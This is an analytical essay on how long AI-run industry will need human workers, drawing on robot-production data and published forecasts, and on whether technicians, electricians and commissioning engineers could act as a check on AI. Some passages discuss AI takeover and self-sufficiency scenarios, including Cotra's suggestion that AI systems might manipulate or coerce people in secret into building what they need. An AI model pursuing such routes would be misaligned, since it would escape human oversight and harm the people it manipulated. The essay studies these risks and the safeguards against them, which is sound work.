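Pay also depends on whether automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks or its more expert ones, as Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement*. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that when software does the routine tasks, the remaining job takes more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their wages can rise while employment falls. If software does the expert tasks instead, more people can do what is left, and employment can rise while wages fall.

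Automation could take over either the easy part of a data centre technician's job or the part that requires the most knowledge. Robots that reseat components and clear simple faults leave technicians with the difficult repairs, while diagnostic software such as Google's HardwareDx takes over the expert work. A data centre could introduce both in the same year, and no one could tell from its payroll which mattered more.

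Workers' bargaining power depends on how much the owner would lose before replacements could start. At the plant that makes pump housings, $100,000 of output a day depends on eight technicians. If training replacements takes a year of 250 working days, losing the technicians could cost the owner up to $25 million. If an AI system could have newcomers doing the job within a five-day working week, the loss would be at most $500,000. The plant would still need eight people, but they could demand much less.

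## Estimating how long the need for humans will last

Four published forecasts help to answer how long automated industry will need people. They look far apart partly because they measure different things:

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2026 | When AI becomes self-sufficient | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Timothy B. Lee, 2026 | The same | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10 to 20% never |
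| Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025 | How fast robots multiply once they can do all physical work | The first doubling takes about a year |
| Damon Binder, 2026 | How fast the economy grows after full automation | Energy output doubles in four to five years |

Only Cotra and Lee forecast a date. The other two estimates are measured from the day machines can do everything, and don't include a forecast of when that will be. Binder wrote in AI Frontiers that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption matter little compared with that 20-year difference.

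### Ten years or fifty

Cotra expects AI to outperform the best human experts by the early 2030s at any work they can do from a computer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, she said that such systems could use human workers to build robots, and within a year or two might control enough machines to run and repair chip factories and gather the raw materials.

Cotra doubts that regulation or habit would delay the AI industry for long. She points out that it is not a heavily regulated consumer business, that its companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and that they can take over the work of slow suppliers. Some of the probability she gives to self-sufficiency also comes from a route that needs few robots, in which very capable AI directs laboratory research and develops tiny machines that copy themselves. Anyone who thinks this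 route is unlikely should expect self-sufficiency later than she does.

Lee has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, and has learned to expect physical technology to take longer than seems necessary. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies. If so, his median of 50 years implies that the prototype is 30 to 40 years away. He gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of "never" because machines made of steel and plastic may never match a body that heals its own cuts.

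### What the two disagree about

Cotra and Lee agree that thousands of humanoid robots exist, but they disagree mainly about why these robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects the problem is mostly the software that controls them, as it was with self-driving cars. In that case, an update with better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee would not be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, but he thinks the robots' hands, balance, battery life and durability are far from good enough.

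Engineers could test whether a robot's body or its software is the limitation by having a skilled person operate the robot remotely. If the person can do the repair, the body is good enough and the software is the problem. Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remote machines for surgery and undersea construction. Those machines were expensive and built for particular jobs, so they don't show whether a cheap general-purpose humanoid could do the same.

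Lee also worries about repair. He imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. If factories made 50 million robots a year, 250 million would eventually be in use if each lasted five years, but fewer than a million if each lasted a week and nobody could repair it. Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but he does not think repair costs can be extrapolated the same way.

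They also disagree about how many people would still be needed once robots did most of the work. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a large AI population with only thousands of people. Lee thinks the number would be much higher because the work is so scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential but robots can do only 99 per cent of the work, someone has to be there to do the rest.

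The number of people needed depends on how quickly each site needs help. If 20,000 essential mines, power stations, ports and factories each needed one person there at all hours, they would need about 100,000 people, since a round-the-clock post takes five. If each site could instead wait for a crew of twenty to visit for a week twice a year, as at an unmanned oil platform, about 18,000 people could cover them all. Reaching Cotra's figure of thousands would take smaller crews or less frequent visits.

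Lee and Cotra also disagree about know-how. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee questions how profitable it would be, since a chip factory might not run much faster without its staff. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, already struggles to meet demand.

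Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change look at the past 150 years, when growth in the richest economies stayed near 2 per cent a year even as electricity, television and computers arrived. Those who expect fast change look at the past 10,000 years, in which growth has sped up many times over. The first group can dismiss the second's arguments as another false prediction of a revolution, and the second can dismiss the first's as another bottleneck that will turn out to be minor.

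Someone who gives Cotra's and Lee's forecasts equal weight should put at least a 25 per cent chance on self-sufficient AI arriving by 2036, and at least a 5 per cent chance on it never arriving. A single date in between would be a poor summary of that view.

### How fast robots could multiply

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. They assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and that the hardware stays as it is today.

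The first method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of its buildings and machines. If all of that went into more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think the stock could grow two to four times faster if very capable AI controlled production, and so double in a year or less.

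The second is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A robot that ran day and night at twice human speed could do the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this to between one and two years because the new factories would be expensive and slow to build. They then lower it to about a year because AI would do the design and management work that now adds to a robot's cost.

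They trust the first method more, and call the whole analysis rough. In their appendix they settle on a doubling time of "a few years" for the real world. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. They also expect growth to speed up as production gets cheaper, with the doubling time halving after every one to five doublings.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains where a delay of a few years would come from. Today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and services but few machine tools, so it would first have to build the industries that build machines. Binder modelled 71 sectors, with robots doing all the work and today's production methods otherwise unchanged. Energy was the slowest of the essential sectors to grow:

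| Assumption | Time for energy output to double |
| --- | --- |
| Factories run the hours they do now | 4.3 years |
| Everything runs day and night | 2.4 years |
| Day and night, with realistic construction times | About 4 years |
| The same, with a one-year construction delay and 30% of output invested | 6.7 years |

In Binder's model, the next doubling takes about half as long, and more than 20 million robots are at work by about the fourth year. These figures help with the last stretch of a forecast, between the day machines could replace everyone and the day there are enough machines to do it. They don't show when people will stop being needed, because Binder assumes that this has already happened.

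### Humanoid production today

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids companies make. Here are four counts for the first half of 2026:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped |
| --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |
| A Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000, from Chinese makers alone |

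The first three figures come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the fourth comes from *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The people counting may define a humanoid differently, so growth rates are reliable only when calculated within one series.

According to the most recent figures from Counterpoint, a market research firm, global shipments of humanoid robots passed 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and 38,000 for the year so far (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, compared with roughly 16,000 in 2025, which would be a doubling about every seven months.

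Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts manufacturing at 13 per cent of shipments and warehousing at 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots in six months. More than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Most of the third quarter's growth came from parks, shops and public venues.

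Denain and Rivière (2026) warn against extrapolating the humanoid trend for this reason. Their study for the research group Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, also covers older kinds of robot. Output of four-legged robots doubles about every ten months, which they consider a more reliable guide. Output of industrial arms doubles about every eight years.

The first parts to run short would be reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that current reducer production, if all of it went into humanoids, would be enough for about 500,000 a year. At the current pace, humanoid makers would reach that ceiling in about two years.

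Reducer makers can expand, though. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

A shortage of people to build robot factories is unlikely to keep humans necessary for long. To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building these would take 40,000 people, about as many as four or five data centre sites like Crusoe's in Abilene take, and that running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

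### Building an estimate from four dates

A forecaster can make a more useful estimate by dating four things separately:

1. Robots can do the work, at least in a demonstration.
2. They do it reliably, at a cost close to a technician's.
3. Enough of them exist.
4. Owners have replaced or adapted the equipment that robots can't service.

People remain necessary until all of these have happened. Some can overlap, as when factories expand while engineers are still improving reliability, but few buyers will order millions of robots before they work well.

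The third date is mostly a matter of doublings. Suppose the world needs about 100 million robots, the lower of Lee's figures. If yearly output starts at 50,000 and doubles ten times, it reaches about 50 million, a thousandfold increase. With a doubling every year, factories would have made about 100 million robots in total by then. The pace matters enormously:

| Time for output to double | Example | When output is a thousand times higher |
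| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | Humanoids in 2026 | 2032 |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's estimate | 2036 |
| 2 years | Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars during their booms | 2046 |
| 8 years | Industrial arms | About 2108 |

The number of robots needed matters less than the pace of doubling. If the world needed only 10 million robots instead of 100 million, it would take about 3.3 fewer doublings to make them. At one doubling a year, there would be enough robots just over three years sooner, which is less than the difference between doubling every year and doubling every two years.

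The fourth date depends on how long equipment lasts. If the number of machines stays constant and each lasts 20 years, owners replace half of them in ten years. Those ten years begin only once the new machines on sale are easy for robots to service.

If the number of machines doubled every year, the old ones would make up only about 11 per cent of the total after three years. But 85 per cent of them would still be running, and they would need nearly as many human hours as before. Owners could avoid that work by scrapping old machines early, which becomes more attractive as new ones get cheaper.

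Here are three sets of invented dates. The fast one is close to Cotra's view, and the slow one is somewhat faster than Lee's:

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots can do the work | 2031 | 2036 | 2050 |
| They do it reliably | 2033 | 2041 | 2060 |
| Output is a thousand times higher | 2036 | 2041 | 2056 |
| The last unsuitable equipment is gone | Not needed | 2056 | 2070 |
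| People are no longer necessary | 2036 | 2056 | 2070 |

The middle column assumes a doubling every 18 months and the slow one every three years. Both assume that robot-friendly equipment goes on sale when robots can first do the work, and that equipment lasts 20 years. In the fast column, robots can service existing equipment, so when the need for humans ends depends on the number of robots. In the other two, it depends on how long old equipment stays in use. A forecaster who expects the middle column should therefore pay less attention to robot production than to the design of pumps, switchgear and pipework in the late 2030s.

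The need for humans ends only when all four events have happened, so the most likely date for each does not give the most likely end date. If each has a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2040 and they are independent, the chance that all four have happened by then is about 6 per cent. If they always happened together, it would be 50 per cent. The actual chance is somewhere between, because better AI would help with all four. Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from how closely linked they think the four are. Cotra expects general progress in AI to solve many physical problems at about the same time.

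### A falling count instead of an end date

A single end date also leaves out most of the change, because the number of people needed would fall for years before reaching zero. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain behind AI and track how many people it requires.

Suppose the number of people needed is now 30 million, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions. Automation would have to halve that number just over thirteen times to bring it down to 3,000. That would take about 13 years at one halving a year, or 40 years at one every three years. Growth in the AI industry would make this harder. If its equipment doubled every year, halving the human work per machine every year would only keep the number at 30 million.

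The need for skilled people could end much earlier. Lee thinks an AI system could run a society by directing human labour a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He expects that this would still take tens of millions of people, and he does not think they would put up with it.

The last step, from thousands of workers to none, could be slow. The remaining jobs would be the ones that had resisted automation longest, and with so few workers left, employers would save very little in wages by automating them. The incentive would have to come from speed, or from AI systems or their owners wanting not to depend on anyone.

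### How past forecasts turned out

The technology research firm Gartner (2021) predicted that half of cloud data centres would use advanced robots with AI by 2025 and run 30 per cent more efficiently as a result. No published count of such data centres seems to exist, but the prediction looks badly wrong for repairs. Microsoft's repair robots were still prototypes in 2024, and Meta was still testing its own in 2026.

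Gartner's forecast might have come closer to being right if read loosely, because its examples of robots included temperature sensors and cameras that read licence plates. Its only example of handling hardware was removing old servers and destroying their drives. A forecast about robots is hard to score unless it specifies the task and how much human help is allowed.

Lee describes a forecast he got wrong. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects the delay came from reliability, repairs, the human labour needed to maintain the robots, and thin profit margins.

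Lee gives a similar account of the self-driving car company Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. He says Waymo's cars now work, but the company will need years to build enough of them and get approval to run them.

Other forecasts have probably been too cautious. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach about 28,000 for the year. Counterpoint's worldwide count passed 38,000 by the end of September, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) suggests that nearly all of them were Chinese. The forecast and the count may not cover quite the same robots.

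Binder's method has produced one accurate forecast. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief, who invented the input-output tables that Binder uses, predicted how much steel the United States would need in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But Leontief was forecasting an economy much like the one he had measured, while Binder applies the tables to an economy without workers, which nobody has measured.

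These few cases suggest that forecasters tend to expect robots to become common in messy places too soon, and can underestimate how many robots factories will make. That is a reason to expect the second and fourth dates to slip more than the third.

### Signs that would change the estimate

Each of the four dates has signs that a forecaster can check every few months:

| Sign | Latest value | What would bring the estimate forward |
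| --- | --- | --- |
| Cabling by robots in data centres | Supervised, and slower than technicians (Meta, 2026) | A robot wires a dense AI rack unaided |
| Failures in factory use | About one per 80 robot-hours over six days (AGIBOT, June 2026) | A year of records, including breakdowns, with thousands of hours between failures |
| Humanoids shipped | Over 38,000 from January to September 2026 | Output keeps doubling yearly beyond 500,000 |
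| Share going to factories and warehouses | 18% in the first half of 2026 | More than half |
| Site labour to fit out a data centre | 12,000 hours per megawatt, or 4,500 if mostly prefabricated | A further large fall, with robots doing part of the rest |
| People needed to keep AI running | Tens of millions (Cotra's guess) | A proper count that falls each year |

Cotra and Lee would both track the number and quality of humanoids, but they would interpret some results differently. If companies automated more and more work with specialised machines and built few humanoids, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee would see it as a sign that people will keep an essential role, because someone has to carry parts to those machines and repair them. He would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even ones with poor hands, since owners could redesign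 equipment with bigger knobs. Cotra would move her dates later if the software that controls robots stopped improving over the next few years.

Robot shipments are the easiest sign to track, but they are easy to misread because they show only that factories can build robots. A robot that dances in a park is little evidence that robots can replace a pump. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, and it describes long-term maintenance as a separate challenge from mass production, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

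Technicians' pay is another useful but ambiguous sign. If robots were replacing data centre electricians, the 32 per cent pay premium that Skillit found on those sites should shrink. But it would also shrink if enough new electricians finished their training or the building boom ended. If pay fell while the number of sites grew and the number of electricians did not, that would be much stronger evidence that robots were replacing them.

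Tesla will provide an early test. *特斯拉人形机器人产线双线推进，马斯克称“量产爬坡史上最难”* (Hu, 2026) reports that the company was installing its first production line for the Optimus humanoid in July and planned an eventual capacity of a million robots a year. Tesla had reportedly asked suppliers to be ready for 2,000 to 2,500 a week by the end of 2026. That would be at least 104,000 a year, about twice what the whole industry is likely to ship in 2026. Musk calls it the hardest production ramp-up in Tesla's history, because almost every part is new. The first robots will collect training data, so meeting the target would bring the third date closer, but not necessarily the first two.

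## Whether the remaining workers could act as a check on AI

As long as AI systems need people to install and repair their equipment, those people could refuse to keep a system running if it did something terrible, or if a company or government used it to do so.

How much protection this offers depends on whether people oversee the system or it only depends on them. A system depends on people if it stops without them. People oversee it if they can see what it does, judge it and correct it. Output at the imaginary pump-housing plant would drop within days if its eight technicians left, but they have no oversight because they need not know who buys the housings or why. An outside auditor who reads the plant's records and can order changes has oversight, though the plant would run without the auditor. The technicians can only keep the whole system running or let it stop, so they can't change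 an individual decision as the auditor can.

### Human labour as a source of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which examines how people could lose control of society step by step without a sudden AI takeover, argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without them. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But governments also need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this need influences institutions more than deliberate steering does, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

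States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to answer less to their citizens, which suggests that a government's need for taxes gives citizens some influence over it. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police and army, and these people can refuse orders. AI could weaken these checks. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, machines could replace police officers, and unions would lose leverage once employers had an AI alternative.

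This argument works much better for a whole population than for a small group of technicians. A government that needs 30 million workers has to keep them all willing to work, but if it needs only 3,000, it can pay them well and ignore everyone else, much as oil states use their revenue to keep elites and the army loyal.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose influence. The workers who install the chips and repair the power supply are among the few who could interrupt that progress, so it matters whether they would.

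### Five premises

The argument that upkeep jobs give humans a check on AI needs all of these to be true:

1. The workers notice that someone is misusing the system, or that the system itself is doing harm.
2. They understand it well enough to judge how serious it is.
3. They are allowed to refuse the work or shut the system down, or can do so anyway.
4. Nobody can quickly replace them.
5. Enough of them act together.

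Dependence supports only the fourth premise. A technician can be irreplaceable and still have no idea what the machines are doing.

### Powers to stop a machine

Workers already have some authority to stop equipment, and the strongest example is lockout. Before technicians reach into a machine, they cut it off from its energy sources and put a padlock on the switch. Under the American lockout rule, issued by the workplace safety regulator OSHA in 1989, each worker attaches a personal lock, and the crew releases any stored energy and checks that the machine has no power. Normally only the person who attached a lock may remove it, so a manager can't restart the machine just because an order is late. If that person has left the site, the employer may remove the lock after trying to reach them, but must make sure they know before they start work again.

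Lockout has an advantage over any power that works through software, because a padlocked switch keeps the electricity off whatever the control system does. But the lockout rule exists to protect people working on a machine, so it would give an electrician no right to lock out a machine that was running properly as a protest.

An emergency stop is quicker and takes no special training. Anyone close enough can press the button, and the machine must not restart just because the button is released. The button usually stops one machine or one line, and a supervisor who disagrees can have the equipment running again within minutes.

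Sign-off gives workers a check on AI before the equipment starts. An engineer tests a new installation and signs a document accepting it. Until then, the owner often can't take over the line, insure it or pay the builder's last invoice. Many countries also require a qualified electrician to certify new wiring. Refusing to sign is easier than stopping a running line, because the engineer only has to wait.

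### Three jobs

A data centre technician, a plant electrician and a commissioning engineer hold these powers to different degrees:

| Premise | Data centre technician | Plant electrician | Commissioning engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notices misuse | Rarely, as tickets describe parts | Notices dangerous machines, seldom what they are for | Sees how the new line behaves, until handover |
| Understands it | Has little to go on | Understands the physical risk | Often, for the equipment tested |
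| May refuse or shut down | Can decline a ticket | Can lock out a machine while working on it | Can withhold a signature |
| Hard to replace quickly | Less so as AI takes over diagnosis | Yes, where the law requires a licence | Yes, but another firm may sign |
| Can act with others | Yes, colleagues share a site | Often has few colleagues | Colleagues work for many firms |

The technician's ticket lists a rack and a faulty part, but not whether the server was designing medicines or helping someone break into a hospital's computers. The repair is the same in both cases. If the technician declines the ticket, the software can send it to someone else.

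All the technicians at a site could walk out together, but the effect would be slow. The cluster of 100,000 GPUs that Google's researchers cite has 80 to 96 failures a day. If it consisted of 12,500 eight-GPU servers and each failure disabled one server until somebody repaired it, a walkout would disable 19 to 23 per cent of the servers in a month. The real loss would be smaller, since restarting fixes some faults. A walkout could hurt an owner who needed the cluster for years, but would do little to stop a cyberattack that took an afternoon. Cutting the power would work much faster, but the site's electricians would have to know there was a reason to do it, and the owner might have copies of the same AI system running elsewhere.

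An electrician can act as a check more easily when the harm is physical. If a robot starts moving outside its marked area, an electrician can see the problem, understand it and isolate the machine within minutes. But the electrician is unlikely to know whether a plant that machines metal tubes is supplying a pump maker or a weapons programme.

Commissioning engineers come closest to oversight, since their job is to find out how a system behaves, including when things go wrong. But they leave after handover, and the owner can then give the line a different task or update its control software, so the system may no longer match what they signed off. They also work for builders under pressure to finish quickly, some of whom already cut commissioning short.

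### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard, override or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A separate article requires companies that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

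These duties are close to the first three premises. But they don't make the overseer hard to replace or help overseers act together, and the company chooses the overseer.

None of this applies yet. A 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates:

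| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act oversight rules for listed uses, such as critical infrastructure and managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act oversight rules for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety requirements inside the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to machines. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in German standard-setting, describes the amendment that made this change as late and contentious. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must reflect the section of the AI Act that includes Article 14. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that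 follows workplace risks in Europe, cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

Most of the Machinery Regulation doesn't depend on those extra rules. It requires emergency stops on most machines. If a machine's behaviour can change as it learns, its control system must keep it within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Someone who changes a machine or its software in a way the maker did not plan, and so creates a new hazard, can take on the maker's legal duties, including a new assessment. This partly solves the problem of the commissioning engineer who has already left.

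These laws leave large gaps in workers' ability to act as a check on AI. AI in a machine is usually treated as high-risk because it is a safety component, and the Omnibus narrows what counts as one. Its recitals exclude AI that only assists users, optimises performance or automates work, so software that schedules a factory or writes repair tickets would probably fall outside the definition.

A ticket system might still count as high-risk if it assigned jobs according to each technician's behaviour, because the AI Act also lists systems that manage workers. But the oversight would then concern how the system treats the technicians, and their employer could have a manager do it. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where misuse could do some of the greatest harm.

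### When technical workers have refused

There is no record of maintenance workers stopping an AI system because of what it was doing. In older cases, technical workers stopped work, or threatened to, when they were hard to replace.

In May 1974 a strike against Northern Ireland's new power-sharing government cut the electricity supply. The British army did not have enough specialists to run the power stations without their staff, and the government collapsed after two weeks. A fairly small group in the right jobs had enormous power, which supports the fourth and fifth premises. But the government was an elected one, and paramilitary groups had helped to enforce the strike by intimidation. Workers who can stop a system may use that power for ends that most people oppose.

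British pit deputies, who carried out the safety inspections that coal mines legally needed, came close to striking in October 1984, when most miners were already on strike over pit closures. After more than 80 per cent of the deputies who voted backed a strike, the coal board offered an independent review of closures and the deputies' union called the strike off. The review's findings did not bind the board, which went on closing pits. The deputies' leverage came from a legal requirement as much as from their skills, since managers could not send just anyone down to inspect.

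Workers can be economically necessary and still lose a dispute if their employer can get by for long enough with less output. This happened to American air traffic controllers, whose skills took years to learn. About 13,000 of them went on strike in August 1981, in breach of a law against strikes by federal employees. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 and barred them from being rehired. Supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike and military controllers kept a reduced schedule of flights going. Rebuilding the workforce took years, but the government was willing to accept that.

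These disputes were about politics, jobs and pay. The protest against Project Maven, Google's contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon with AI, is closer to the kind of refusal that a check on AI would need. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the contract and about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew it. The protesters included software engineers who could find out what the project was for, but a technician replacing a cable in one of Google's data centres would have had no way of knowing which servers handled the footage. Google then pledged not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025.

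### When AI gives the instructions

AI-directed labour would weaken several premises of the argument that workers could act as a check on AI. A Meta worker complained to WIRED that managers no longer want independent thinkers and prefer "smart hands", a term Novara Media quotes as meaning people "just capable enough to follow AI instructions and not mess anything up". Meta replied that it needs more workers. Both claims could be true, since a company can hire more people while expecting each of them to know less.

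Two Meta workers also said that the company wants to centralise some roles in lower-cost areas. If diagnosis moved to a distant office and only the manual work stayed on site, no one would both understand a fault and have physical access to the machine.

Directing workers with AI also makes them quicker to replace, as in the pump-housing plant, and the equipment involved could make it harder for them to organise. Forethought imagines manual workers wearing phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can watch what they do and advise them in real time. Whoever runs that system would also know who had slowed down and who had been talking to whom. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which analyses how AI shifts power between citizens, companies and the state, argues that software that sets pay and monitors performance separately for each worker breaks up collective bargaining positions faster than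 workers can organise.

AI could also make technicians better informed by explaining what a machine does and why a repair matters. This would help them act as a check on AI only if they could trust the explanations. A technician whose only source of information about a data centre is the AI system that runs it has no independent way to judge that system.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge described in 1983 how automation weakens the skills people need when it fails. Operators who seldom control a process by hand become slower and clumsier at it, and they forget how the process behaves because they no longer see the results of their own actions. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than an ordinary operator. Bainbridge also cited evidence that even motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a source where very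 little happens.

Under the Machinery Regulation's ergonomic rules, which the technical website Certifico reproduces, designers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. It is therefore odd to rely on a person watching a screen all day as the safeguard against a failing AI system.

Maintenance workers should lose less skill than control-room operators, because they use their hands every day. They will probably lose diagnosis first, as software takes it over, but diagnosis is the skill that would help them notice a machine doing something strange.

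The damage can stay hidden for a long time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), on companies that replace staff with AI, distinguishes visible output from the human review, training and institutional competence that support it. Output may hold up well while these decline. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can do the work. At Meta's data centre in Altoona, some workers already expect robots to have replaced them within a few years, which gives people little reason to spend four years learning a trade.

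A shortage of trainees would make the remaining experts harder to replace, so their leverage could grow for a while even as fewer people were able to judge the systems.

Bainbridge's remedy was to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. A data centre could ask technicians to diagnose a sample of faults before they see the software's answer. This takes time, and Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems, which need people to step in least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

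### A willing minority

A refusal fails if enough other people are willing to do the work. Cotra points out that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing some people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. Money alone may be enough. The owner of the pump-housing plant earns $100,000 a day from work that costs $4,000, and so could offer strike-breakers up to 25 times normal pay before closing became cheaper.

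Suppose a data centre needs 20 technicians and 1,000 people within reach have the training. A refusal to work would fail if 2 per cent of them took the jobs. If AI guidance let any of 100,000 fit adults do the work, 0.02 per cent would be enough. Strikes rarely need such near-unanimous support to succeed.

As the number of people needed falls, each worker matters more, but a refusal to work should get harder to sustain because owners who need few workers can get by with very poor substitutes. In their published debate, Cotra and Lee discuss an AI population that needs only about a thousand unskilled people to do its physical work. Lee replies that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

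Lee expects AI to need tens of millions of people. A refusal to work by that many would be much harder to break than a refusal by a small workforce, because even a large minority who kept working could not keep everything running. The check is therefore strongest while AI still needs many people, which may be before anyone sees a reason to use it.

### Making the check stronger

Governments could strengthen the weak premises by law. Licensing would make workers harder to replace, because a company can't hand an earpiece to a newcomer if the law reserves the work for someone with a licence. Electrical work already has rules of this kind. *EN 50110-2:2023* (2023), from the European electrical standards body CENELEC, collects the national requirements, including those on proof of competence for dangerous work. Licensing has drawbacks when electricians are scarce, and its value as a check depends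 on who issues the licences. A government that was misusing AI could withdraw them from workers who refused to cooperate, much as Reagan barred the striking air traffic controllers from returning.

Requiring two engineers to sign off makes it harder to rely on a minority who would sign anything. If one engineer in ten would do so, a randomly chosen pair would both sign about once in a hundred cases. If the owner picks the pair, the chance could be close to one in ten or higher, so someone independent has to appoint at least one of them. Requiring new signatures after major software changes would also keep the check in place after handover.

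Workers can't learn from either measure what a system is being used for. Inspectors with a right to see records could find out, and they don't need to be the people who do the repairs. Havtil's investigation of the Oseberg gangway accident is an example of this working for physical safety, even though Havtil's staff don't keep the platform running. An inspector of a data centre would need access to customers' identities and workloads, which operators have strong commercial and privacy reasons to refuse.

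Technicians will sometimes see things that inspectors miss, so protecting those who report them also matters. EU whistleblower law covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, and a 1989 directive protects workers who leave their post because of serious and imminent danger. Neither gives technicians a general right to refuse work on a system that harms people elsewhere. Such a right would be hard to draft, because every repair in a data centre contributes a little to everything its customers do.

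Legal powers such as inspection and sign-off can outlast dependence on human labor. A government can require a human signature on a new production line long after robots have learned to build one. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rules would last, because companies and countries that kept people involved would lose ground to those that did not. Their argument is weaker for rules that cost little, and a signature costs far less than a crew of technicians. But the person signing would need to understand the line, and once nobody learned the trade on the job, governments would have to pay to train people just to inspect and sign off.
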